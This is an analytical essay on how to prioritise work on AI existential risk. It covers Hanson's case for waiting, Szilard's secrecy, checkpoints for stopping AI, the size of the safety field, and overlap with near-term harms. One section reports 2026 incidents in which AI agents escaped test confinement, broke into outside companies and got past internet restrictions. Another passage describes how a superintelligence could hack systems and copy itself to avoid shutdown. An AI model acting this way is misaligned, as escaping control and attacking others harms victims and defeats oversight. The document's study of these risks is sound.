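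This calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt therefore built a second model in which each field keeps growing exponentially, so anyone who increases its total by 1% now also increases every later total by 1%. The arrival date then stops mattering, and the comparison depends instead on how much work each problem has received so far. His colleagues' median estimate was that the late case had received three times as much. That gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the late case is about one and a half times as valuable in this model. He meant the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

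In 2015 almost everyone thought AGI was much more likely to arrive late than early. If the two cases are now equally likely and the other medians still hold, work on the early case is 15 times as valuable as work on the late case in the first model and three times as valuable in the second. Spending on the field has grown so much that the other medians have surely changed too, but the two models gave opposite results only because early AGI seemed unlikely.

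The fivefold advantage also depends on the logarithmic rule. If returns follow a square-root law instead, as they may in young fields, the advantage shrinks to a factor of about 1.1. The example also treats the problem as equally hard in both cases. But if AGI comes soon, a solution that needs many steps in sequence may be out of reach, however many people work on it. Much research would help in either case, so a donor's choice is less stark than the arithmetic implies. Cotton-Barratt compared only different kinds of work on existential risk, so his models can't show that any of it should come before work on near-term harms.

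### Hanson's case for saving

The economist Robin Hanson has argued for years that people should mostly wait. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that people will know more later and that money saved now will buy more then. He asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to work on nuclear war or social media addiction. He argued that they would have had no idea where to begin, and that founding an academic field for the purpose would have been absurd.

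Hanson agrees that AI will eventually deserve a lot of effort. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he argues that people have usually learned to control a technology from the details of how it works in practice. If an AI system that schedules a firm's taxis stopped sending them to passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. He expects competition, law and liability insurance to limit most of the damage, as they do when human managers stop obeying a company's owners.

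Hanson allows one main exception, explained in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017). "Foom" is a nickname for a sudden, local explosion of intelligence, in which one small team's AI system becomes more powerful than the rest of the world within hours or months. Nobody could then learn from early mistakes, so all the useful work would have to be done beforehand. Hanson thinks foom is unlikely because innovation usually comes in many small steps. Even the record of the best locomotives since about 1800 is fairly smooth. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* treats this question as a huge part of the disagreement.

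How long a donor should wait depends on when AGI arrives. In the example with a 20% chance of early AGI, money saved for the late case is no help if AGI comes early. To compensate, it must buy five times as much work later, which takes 33 years at a return of 5% a year after inflation. Waiting could still be worthwhile if later research is better targeted. If it is ten times better targeted, as Ord thought possible in 2014, the fivefold advantage of acting now becomes a twofold advantage of waiting. Poor targeting was a reasonable worry when AGI seemed about 30 years away and nobody knew what it would be built from, but it is much less convincing if AGI will resemble systems that researchers can already study.

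Money can also be saved more easily than labour. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a reply to Hanson, and the discussion beneath it argue that a researcher who spends ten years on other work does not become two researchers. Extra people may not make up for lost time either, since fifty Einsteins would not have found general relativity fifty times as fast as one. The reply adds that AI systems could take over the economy gradually, without a sudden explosion, and that systems built without safeguards might be cheaper, which would make it hard for safer ones to displace them. Hanson answered that solving problems depends mostly on total resources, and that work on actual systems would be more useful than philosophy done in advance.

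In 2019 Hanson thought AI was at least a century away, and the comparison with the year 1000 depends on AI being that distant. He also expected concrete signs of trouble to appear before it was too late, and wanted to delay most of the spending until they did. AI agents have now broken out of tests and attacked real companies, so by his own criterion there is more reason to spend now than to save.

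### Collingridge's dilemma and Szilard's secret

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a difficulty with waiting for a technology's faults to appear. While the technology is new, people can change it easily but can't tell what harm it will do. By the time they can tell, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He advised choosing decisions that are easy to reverse, so that mistakes do less harm. For AI, this advice favours measures such as keeping a human alternative to an automated service, which would be useful even if nobody could predict how the automated service will fail.

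The physicist Leo Szilard acted about as early as anyone could. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, more than five years before anyone announced the discovery of fission, and later assigned a patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In early 1939, when uranium began to look suitable for a chain reaction, he asked other physicists not to publish their results. Enrico Fermi thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, by which he meant ten per cent. His colleague Isidor Rabi objected that a ten per cent chance is not remote if it could kill you.

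Szilard's first attempt at secrecy failed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published that spring, and German physicists alerted their government in April. But in 1940, during the war, American scientists agreed to withhold papers, including Fermi's measurement showing that pure graphite could be used in a reactor. German scientists tested less pure graphite, rejected it and relied on scarce heavy water, although historians disagree about how much this delayed them.

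Acting early helped, then, but voluntary restraint worked only after an obvious emergency had persuaded nearly everyone. Acting early also had a consequence that Szilard came to regret, because the 1939 letter he helped Albert Einstein write drew President Roosevelt's attention to the bomb. By July 1945, when Szilard and about 70 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use it on Japan without first giving the country a chance to surrender, scientists no longer had much influence over the decision. Szilard's case may not be representative, since people remember him because he was right and have forgotten most of those who warned early of dangers that never came.

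### Chances to stop

A more optimistic argument for waiting is that people will have several chances to notice the danger and intervene before a superintelligence could destroy humanity. Steven Pinker gives a short version in *Enlightenment Now*. If someone imagines an all-powerful, malevolent computer that nobody can switch off, he writes, the way to deal with it is "don't build one".

Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people alive, because AI systems depend on them for electricity, chips and cables. It could do without people only if machines ran every mine, power station, chip factory and shipping route, and robotics is progressing much more slowly than software. Each major step towards such an economy would be a chance to reconsider, as would any plan to give AI control of weapons of mass destruction. Richards and colleagues think governments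 should prevent AI from gaining that control, however intelligent it is. They would rely on the kind of training and software already used against online fraud if a system tried to manipulate people into helping it.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt the checkpoints that come after superintelligence exists. By definition it would be better than people at planning and persuasion, so it could earn money on financial markets, hack into other systems, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. This argument may underestimate the physical obstacles. Even with an excellent plan, a chip factory takes years to build, and the system would need human labour in the meantime. But it could keep people alive and obedient for their labour without leaving them in charge, so humanity could survive and still lose control permanently.

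Swoboda and colleagues find the earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all, more promising. It requires people to recognise a dangerous system before they finish it, and to cooperate in stopping everyone who might build one. Both are difficult, because new abilities sometimes appear in AI models unexpectedly and companies that profit from progress have reasons to play down the danger. Laboratories ignored the request for a pause in 2023. Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks people should take the option more seriously, and her *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) calls not building the dangerous machine a basic and obvious thing to consider.

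Having many checkpoints is less reassuring if people tend to fail at all of them for the same reason. Suppose there are five, and people have a 50% chance of stopping at each. If the chances are independent, the danger gets past all five about 3% of the time. Now suppose that in half of possible futures competition is so fierce that people have only a 10% chance of stopping at each checkpoint, while in the other half they have a 90% chance. The average for a single checkpoint is still 50%, but the danger gets past all five about 30% of the time. Reducing the pressure to compete could therefore do more good than adding a sixth checkpoint.

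### Whether anyone would agree that the time had come

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks people waiting for a clear warning will never get one. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Five of eight groups of three ordinary students did nothing, even when they were coughing. Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish. When a fire alarm sounds, everyone knows at once that leaving is acceptable. He expects no event to do the same for AGI, because people will always be able to argue about what the signs mean.

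Yudkowsky cites historical cases in which even inventors misjudged how close they were. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Fermi produced a chain reaction three years after calling it a remote possibility. Yudkowsky also once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

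Grace (2021) agrees that embarrassment makes people too slow to act, but doubts that they are waiting for an alarm or need one. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, an alarm also rang, and a woman surrounded by actors still stayed where she was. People usually come to accept a danger through accumulating evidence, argument, and a few individuals willing to look silly first. Grace doesn't think this process is obviously good enough for AI, but she thinks people can improve it. On Yudkowsky's account, they can only act before they are convinced or wait until it is too late.

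Hanson told AI Impacts that if people raise the alarm decades too soon, the public may have learned to ignore them by the time the problem is acute. But Cotton-Barratt pointed out that too few people may be willing to prepare for early AGI, because someone who prepares for a 1% chance of it will look wrong 99 times out of 100, even if preparing was sensible.

Researchers' opinions since 2017 partly fit both Grace's account and Yudkowsky's. Expected dates for AGI have moved much closer without any single event settling the matter, much as Grace would predict. Yet the researchers in the Cybernews survey still disagreed about whether AGI already existed, the kind of disagreement Yudkowsky expected to last almost to the end.

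### What happened in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

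The victim therefore raised the alarm, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents a week after it ended. Hanson's taxi firm would find out sooner because its own passengers would complain. OpenAI's customers had no reason to notice because the agents were harming another company. OpenAI still contained the agents once it identified them, as the checkpoints argument predicts for systems well short of superintelligence.

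Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April, Anadolu Agency reported. The public may therefore have learned of the earliest case more than three months after it happened. The company disclosed a fourth incident in September.

OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and held back until 28 August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks for rewards. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. These pauses slowed both companies in a fierce competition, and no law had required them. But they came after the harm, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

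OpenAI had also defined a warning sign in advance, a "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. On 1 September it publicly announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach that level, and two days later it began releasing the model. OpenAI responded to the warning sign by controlling access. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking, and OpenAI said it would limit the full abilities to a small group of testers.

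On 20 September, 23 days after the large training run restarted, an OpenAI agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. Within days it said it would also pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government sites. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its instructions in internal tests. This was a considerable improvement on July, because this time the company found the problem itself and acted before the product reached the public.

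Companies have found it harder to agree. After the employees' letter in July, Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could do alone, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

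On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. Nobody disputed that summer's incidents, yet the most powerful people involved still disagreed about whether to slow down, which supports Yudkowsky's view. But companies had also stopped work they wanted to continue because of the incidents, which Grace's account explains better than his.

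People obey fire alarms partly because they have practised leaving the building since childhood. The equivalent for AI would be an agreement, made before the next incident, on which test results must stop which kinds of training and who may allow it to restart. The auditors in the White House accord could check whether a company kept to such an agreement, but a company that ignored the auditors would break no law.

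## How many people should study the risk, and which

Checking whether an AI company keeps to a safety agreement takes auditors, security engineers and lawyers. A decade ago, people who worried about superintelligence mostly hoped that a few good philosophers and mathematicians would take up the problem. Several authors came close to arguing that only such people should ever study it, though none seems to have gone that far. Some of their reasons still apply.

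### A couple of bright people

The nearest thing to this view appeared in May 2015, in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. Scott Alexander collected what prominent computer scientists had said about superintelligence and concluded that sceptics and believers wanted much the same thing. Both thought that "a couple of bright people" should start on the problem and that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research, though the sceptics put more emphasis on avoiding panic and the believers on starting the work. Even Yann LeCun, probably the most vocal sceptic, wanted people to plan precautions and set up ethics panels like the bioethics panels of the 1970s and 1980s.

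Alexander was describing a first step at a time when hardly anyone worked on the problem. He set no upper limit on the number of people, and one reader replied that he wanted more than a few to start.

Bostrom had explained a year earlier why philosophers and mathematicians should help. In the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, he called the work "philosophy with a deadline". He argued that proving a theorem mostly gives the world that theorem sooner. If superintelligence is coming, later minds could settle the old questions of philosophy and mathematics much faster, as long as humanity survives until then. He concluded that today's thinkers should put those questions aside and help ensure that humanity survives. His argument concerns how philosophers and mathematicians should use their time, and is not a reason for other people to stay out of the work.

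The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) chose its problems partly because few other people were working on them. In its 2014 research agenda, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote that making a real system safe would eventually take much more work, most of which nobody could begin without knowing its design. A small team was enough for the work they thought possible at the time.

By November 2022, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then spending a year at OpenAI, thought the AI safety field had split into branches. He described them in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* and compared them to religious denominations in the blog post *Reform AI Alignment*. The "Orthodox" branch followed Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI, while "Reform" already included a large share of the safety researchers in universities and companies. According to Aaronson, many Orthodox members saw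 little value in public outreach because they thought most people could not understand the issue, whereas Reform members felt obliged to win broad public support for whatever policy they favoured.

The Orthodox position, as Aaronson describes it, comes closest to reserving the subject for specialists. But he disagreed with that school, and its leading figures no longer act that way. In 2025, after MIRI turned to public communication, Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

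### Reasons to keep the group small

In 2014 the open questions were largely conceptual. Nobody had a system resembling a superintelligence, so a hundred engineers would have had nothing to test. One person can find a good definition or proof that everyone else can then use.

A small field also attracts less attention. LeCun complained in 2013 that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades", because funders cut research budgets when the technology fell short of expectations. A large profession devoted to superintelligence might have encouraged people to think it was close. That worry made sense when AI companies rarely talked about superintelligence. Now that several openly aim to build it, a few hundred more safety researchers will hardly change what the public expects.

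Safety research can also speed up AI development, which is one argument for keeping it secret. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new research unpublished by default. Secrecy is easier for a small group than a large one, but outsiders can't correct mistakes in work they never see.

Some people also think that very few are capable of the work. If so, that may be a reason to recruit widely, because talented people are hard to identify in advance. Many of the main research fellowships in AI safety accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but even good selection methods predict only moderately well how someone will perform. Suppose that one candidate in a hundred can make real progress and nobody can tell which one. A field of 50 people chosen at random would then have a 61% chance of containing no such person, while a field of 500 would have a chance below 1%. Real selection does better than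 chance, so the advantage of a large field is smaller than this, but selection would have to be extremely good to remove it.

Diminishing returns are the most precise reason. Under the logarithmic rule, in which *k* measures how much benefit a field offers, growth from 100 people to 200 adds:

> *k* ln 200 − *k* ln 100 = *k* ln 2 ≈ 0.69*k*

If *n* people studying the risk produce total returns of *k* ln *n*, growth from 1,000 people to 2,000 adds the same amount as growth from 100 to 200, although it takes ten times as many recruits. The first hundred people contribute about 4.6*k*, and the next thousand only 2.4*k*. If returns instead grow with the square root of the number of people, growth from 1,000 to 2,000 adds about three times as much as growth from 100 to 200, but each recruit still adds less than the one before.

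So the first few people matter most, but whether the next recruit should join them depends on how much good she could do elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 people work on existential risk and 10,000 on near-term harms. Under the logarithmic rule, she would do more good on existential risk unless *k* were more than ten times as large for near-term harms. Limiting the existential risk field to 100 people would be right only if her alternatives were even better than that.

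### From concepts to experiments

The argument that a few thinkers were enough depended on there being nothing to test. In a May 2023 talk, also called *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson (2023) said that progress in science usually requires data or a clear mathematical theory, so that researchers have something outside themselves to check their ideas against. He thought alignment had lacked both until very recently, and he found the change exciting. His list of promising work included tests for dangerous abilities, ways to detect hidden "backdoors" in a model, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network.

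Mathematicians can still contribute to such work. Aaronson's background was in quantum complexity theory (Filan, 2023). At OpenAI he worked on watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in a language model's output so that people can later identify the output. The idea is mathematical, but someone has to build the watermark into a product, test whether paraphrasing removes it, and persuade a company to use watermarking.

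Much of what went wrong in 2026 required still other skills. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, investigators had to reconstruct what hundreds of programs had done on another company's computers. David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI, has since left the company and argued that it fixes problems only after they appear. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he cited a "kill switch" that failed to stop a rogue agent. He wants AI companies to rely on safety experts from aviation and nuclear engineering, who design systems so that no single fault or human error leads to disaster. Those industries learned to do this partly from accidents that killed thousands of people. Their methods may not cover a machine that deliberately looks for a way around the safeguards, but their engineers are familiar with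 switches that fail.

Legal drafting can matter as much as engineering. Late in 2026 Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, criticised a leaked draft of a federal AI law that he says Anthropic had been promoting. As he describes it, the government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to one particular court. The Secretary would have to prove an imminent risk, and the order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. A mathematician could show that a model was dangerous and still not notice that such a law made the model nearly impossible to stop. Wiblin wants more investigative journalists, advocates and company employees who are willing to object. He thinks this kind of pressure has achieved a lot for little effort, though its effect is hard to separate from other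 influences on a company.

### What like-minded people miss

Members of a small group who share a background can also share a mistake. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 specialists about the future of AI and the errors their own field had made. They didn't agree on a list of errors, but common complaints were that the field relied too much on theory, was too insular, had too little independent thought and had long ignored policy. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so these were not the complaints of hostile outsiders. However, nobody from MIRI, which many of them criticised, was available for an interview, so the organisation's response is missing.

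One of their disagreements shows why variety is useful. Seven of them expected the first human-level AI to be broadly similar to today's language models, and four expected something quite different. Daniel Filan, who also interviewed Aaronson, recalled that many people once expected general intelligence to come from systems like AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go. He wondered whether people were now making the same mistake about language models. If everyone in the field had agreed with the seven, nobody would be preparing for the possibility that the other four were right.

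In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued more broadly that a small, unrepresentative group had built the study of existential risk on contested moral ideas, including longtermism and the belief that humanity should aim for a vast, technologically advanced future. Someone without those beliefs might define the danger differently and accept different remedies. Cremer and Kemp wanted the field to include more points of view and to give the public a say, for instance through citizens' deliberation. They also reported that some colleagues had privately worried about losing funding if they criticised leading figures. If that worry is common, a field that depends on a few donors will get less criticism than it needs.

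Nobody votes on whether a proof is correct, and whether a test reliably detects deception is likewise a matter for specialists. But the study of existential risk also raises questions that are not, such as whether to accept a 1% risk of extinction in return for earlier medical advances. Everyone would bear the consequences of that choice. A few philosophers can clarify it, but they have no authority to make it for everyone else. Cremer and Kemp's criticism is therefore strongest where research turns into policy advice, and it gives little reason to put a citizens' panel in charge of a laboratory.

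### What counts as safety research

The size of the field depends heavily on its definition. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) object to treating AI safety as mainly a project to prevent existential catastrophe. They think this framing may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons and mislead the public about what the field does. It could also lead people who doubt the warnings of extinction to resist safety measures in general.

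To see what safety researchers study, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases of mainly peer-reviewed work for papers on AI or machine learning with some form of "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. They then followed citations, starting from 11 influential papers, to find important work the search had missed. They found 2,666 papers in the databases and 117 through citations. After they removed papers that were not mainly about AI, had no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use, 383 remained.

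The largest group of these papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data or damaged images that cause a program to make classification errors. The second largest was about systems that people cannot properly monitor or understand. The smallest of the eight groups covered "undesirable behavior", including agents that rewrite their own code or resist correction, and contained the papers that discuss existential risk directly. The most common type of research was building and testing algorithms. About a tenth of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without any experiment.

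This result is partly due to the search method. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, so the search was bound to find many papers about noisy data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the review mostly left out online forums and preprints, where much work on existential risk appears. Their search also ended on 1 November 2023, and research on language models has changed a lot since. The review is good evidence that many people do useful safety work without any interest in superintelligence. But it can't establish how many should study superintelligence, since a hundred papers on damaged images may do nothing to stop a system from deceiving its developers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh themselves want research on existential risk to continue.

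A broad definition may also win more support. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gave machine learning researchers a description of safety that included making systems "more robust" and "more trustworthy". Of those researchers, 68% wanted the field to have a higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016. The rise may partly reflect the different definitions, so it is only weak evidence that researchers had changed their minds.

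### The latest counts

About 1,100 people worked full time at organisations concerned with AI safety in 2025, according to a rough estimate from public information. Some 600 of them did technical research, and the other 500 worked on policy, advocacy and similar matters. The total in 2022 was about 400. For the largest companies, the columnist Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to search online profiles, company websites and news articles for safety staff. She published the result in March 2026, in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

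The most recent count of papers is in Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). They used 216 keywords to pick out possible safety and ethics papers from the full proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025, then used a language model to discard the irrelevant ones.

| What the count includes | Number |
|---|---|
| Full-time workers at organisations concerned with AI safety, 2025 | about 1,100 |
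| Safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, 2026 | 373 of more than 11,000 employees |
| Conference papers on safety only | 2,874 |
| Conference papers on ethics only | 2,959 |
| Conference papers on both | 609 |
| All papers at the same conferences | 102,329 |
| Authors of safety papers only | 9,634 |
| Authors of ethics papers only | 7,264 |
| Authors whose work covers both | 3,792 |
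| People AI Impacts found who had published at six leading AI venues in one year | 19,874 |

None of these figures measures work on existential risk alone. The estimate of 1,100 includes the AI Now Institute, whose staff mainly study present harms, and it leaves out many university researchers who don't describe their work as AI safety. The company figure includes people who try to prevent chatbots from worsening users' mental health, as well as some temporary fellows. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its safety staff was far too low, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called their figures too low, but none of the three would give its own. The two counts of workers can't simply be added together, because some people appear in both.

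The number of authors is much larger because it includes anyone who helped write even one relevant paper in about five years. Only 4,564 of the 20,690 had written two or more. Papers on safety alone made up 2.8% of all papers at the twelve conferences, and papers on ethics alone made up 2.9%. Three of the twelve specialise in ethics, safety or security, so the shares must be lower at general AI conferences. Safety research is a small part of AI research on any of these measures, but it is about as large as ethics research at these conferences.

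Roytburg and Miller also report that 83% of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics. Judging by their figures for each community, this percentage leaves out authors who have worked on both, who make up 51% of the people with at least two papers. The two communities are therefore less isolated than they appear from the 83% figure. Even so, 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of the connections between them, so they could become much more separate if a few people left.

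### Whom the field needs next

Under the logarithmic rule, the best division of people between two problems is in proportion to *k*, which gives a rough guide to how large each field should be. Suppose 10,000 people are available to reduce the dangers of AI. Someone who thinks work on existential risk offers four times as much as work on near-term harms should want 8,000 people on the first and 2,000 on the second. Someone who thinks the reverse should still want 2,000 on existential risk, nearly twice the estimate for 2025. A field of 50 would be right only if existential risk offered about 0.5% of the total benefit. The figure of 10,000 is invented, but the proportions are the same for any number.

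A field of a few thousand people therefore seems easier to defend than one of a few dozen. By the same reasoning, not everyone should work on existential risk, because each additional person who moves to it contributes less there and is a greater loss to the work they leave. In the example, moving the last 2,000 people from near-term harms would increase the number working on existential risk by only a quarter and leave nobody to help people like Kimberlee Williams.

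The rule treats workers as interchangeable, but the field has plenty of applicants for some jobs and too few for others. Research fellowships are expected to produce between 2,000 and 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the field's workforce in 2025. Many are at the start of their careers and need supervision, but experienced researchers who can provide it are scarce. If one supervisor can guide five beginners, a new supervisor may add more than a sixth beginner would. Organisations also struggle to find experienced managers and people who understand both the technology and government. Only about 30 to 60 people decide how to divide hundreds of millions of dollars a year among AI safety projects.

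The field should therefore recruit more security engineers, experienced research managers and lawyers than theorists. Philosophers and mathematicians still have work to do, such as deciding what would count as proof that a system is honest, but they no longer need to make up most of the field. Many other people can help without joining it. For example, an aviation engineer could spend a month checking whether an AI company's emergency shutdown works.

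## Where the same measures serve both aims and where they conflict

A working emergency shutdown could stop an AI agent from breaking into another company's computers today, and might one day stop a much more dangerous system. Whoever pays for it doesn't have to decide which danger matters more. The dispute over priority matters less if many measures serve both aims in this way, or if near-term harms themselves make an existential catastrophe more likely.

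### Near-term harms that raise other risks

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that existing AI can make a catastrophe more likely even if nobody ever builds AGI. It borrows from Toby Ord the idea of a risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to deal with, though it may not threaten humanity by itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which humanity might well survive but which could lead governments to build and use much worse weapons.

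Their causal diagram has arrows from AI, through its effects on governments, companies, citizens and public information, to dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. One path goes through social media:

1. Companies use AI to choose the posts that hold people's attention longest.
2. Posts that make people angry tend to do this well, so false and divisive claims spread.
3. In a pandemic, people who believe such claims refuse masks and vaccines.
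4. The disease spreads further, and a deadly enough one could do permanent damage to civilisation.

Covid-19 gives some support to the first three steps, but the last is speculative, because a disease that killed half the people it infected would probably frighten many who were careless about Covid. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately say little about AI's benefits, such as help with designing vaccines, so their diagram can't show whether AI makes pandemics more dangerous overall.

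Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively consider AI's effect on relations between countries the most important of the effects they compare, because it bears on five of the six dangers they examine. An arms race, for instance, could divert money from other problems, make war more likely and tempt developers to neglect safety. AI surveillance bears on only one danger, a permanent repressive regime. They rightly call such comparisons speculative, since a strong link to one danger can matter more than weak links to five.

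Even a weak link between near-term harms and extinction risk may justify some spending. Suppose the risk of extinction from a pandemic is 0.1%, and that online falsehoods raise it by a tenth, or 1 in 10,000. Spending $1 billion against falsehoods would break even, at a risk reduction of 1 in 8 million, if it removed only 1/800 of that increase. But the same money spent directly on preventing pandemics could address the whole risk, which is eleven times as large as the increase. The link therefore adds to the case for near-term work that is already worthwhile, but it is a poor reason to choose such work as the best way to prevent extinction.

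### Many smaller failures at once

Ord describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that one could also build up gradually. In what she calls accumulative risk, AI causes many smaller disruptions that weaken the economy, politics and public trust, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

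Her example is set in 2040 and involves no superintelligence. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack larger targets. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of news cannot agree on what has happened, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

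What makes the scenario dangerous is that each failure makes the next more likely. Suppose a collapse requires five systems to fail in the same year, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all five happen together once in 100,000 years. But if the first failure raises the chance of the second to 30%, and the later ones then have chances of 50%, 70% and 90%, the probability is:

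> 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.9%

That is nearly a thousand times higher. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why someone might see little danger in any one AI harm and a great deal in all of them together. If so, one remedy may be to keep failures from spreading, for example by making sure that hospitals can work without the internet.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and that Covid showed how fast a local crisis can become a global one. Her reply explains why a collapse might reach every country, but not why survivors could never rebuild. A permanent collapse would need some further cause, such as a nuclear war or a regime that nobody could overthrow. She offers no probability for her scenario and wants researchers to test the idea with simulations.

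If she is right, only some near-term work also addresses existential risk. Widespread distrust of news could plausibly weaken a society's response to a disaster. The wrongful arrest of Kimberlee Williams did not noticeably increase the risk of civilisational collapse, but the police should still have avoided it.

### Fixing ordinary carelessness and malice

Some critics of the warnings about superintelligence think the real danger lies in people, who believe hype, skip checks or use AI to hurt others. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty. In slightly shortened form, it runs:

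1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human failings.
2. People can therefore reduce the risk by reducing those failings.
3. They have good reasons to do that anyway.
4. There is therefore little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

Two incidents give the argument some support. Detectives in Fargo wrongly assumed that another police force had checked bank pictures, and in 2026 Anthropic's models broke into real organisations because people had misconfigured tests. In both cases someone trusted a safeguard that was not there. An organisation that checked such assumptions would be safer with any kind of AI.

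Swoboda and colleagues object mainly to the last step. Good reasons to reduce carelessness don't show that studying superintelligence is unnecessary, and people may have to study it to learn which kinds of carelessness matter most. They also doubt the first premise, because several research groups could each behave responsibly and still publish results that are dangerous only in combination. A defender could call the failure to foresee the combination a human failing too, but by that standard every accident with any technology is a human failing, and the premise doesn't help anyone decide what to fix.

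People may also be unable to reduce their failings enough. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun are both leading experts, yet they disagree so completely about the danger that one of them must be badly wrong. Being more careful also helps less than one might hope when a single mistake could be fatal. If 100 organisations each have a 1% chance per year of making such a mistake, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 63%. Halving each organisation's chance lowers that only to 39%. Reducing carelessness is worth doing for both aims, but a safe system would also have to withstand the carelessness that remains.

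### Securing the weapons first

John Sotos, a doctor and retired US Air Force colonel, points out in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) that an intelligence cut off from the world can't hurt anyone. It needs what he calls peripheral systems, such as nuclear weapons, biotechnology or means of communication. Stalin killed about a million people in two years because he controlled the Soviet security apparatus, and he could not have done so in Switzerland. People already control several peripheral systems that could end civilisation, so Sotos wants to make those safe before worrying about superintelligence.

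He supports this with a calculation. If some number of people are able to end civilisation, and each has the same small probability of doing so in a given year, the median time that civilisation survives is roughly:

> 0.69 ÷ (number of people × yearly probability for each)

If each of 3,000 molecular biologists has a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation each year, the chance that one of them will have done so reaches 50% after 231 years. Adding a superintelligence that is no more likely to end it than any one of them shortens that time by at most 28 days. If there are already 30,000 biologists, it shortens the time by less than seven hours.

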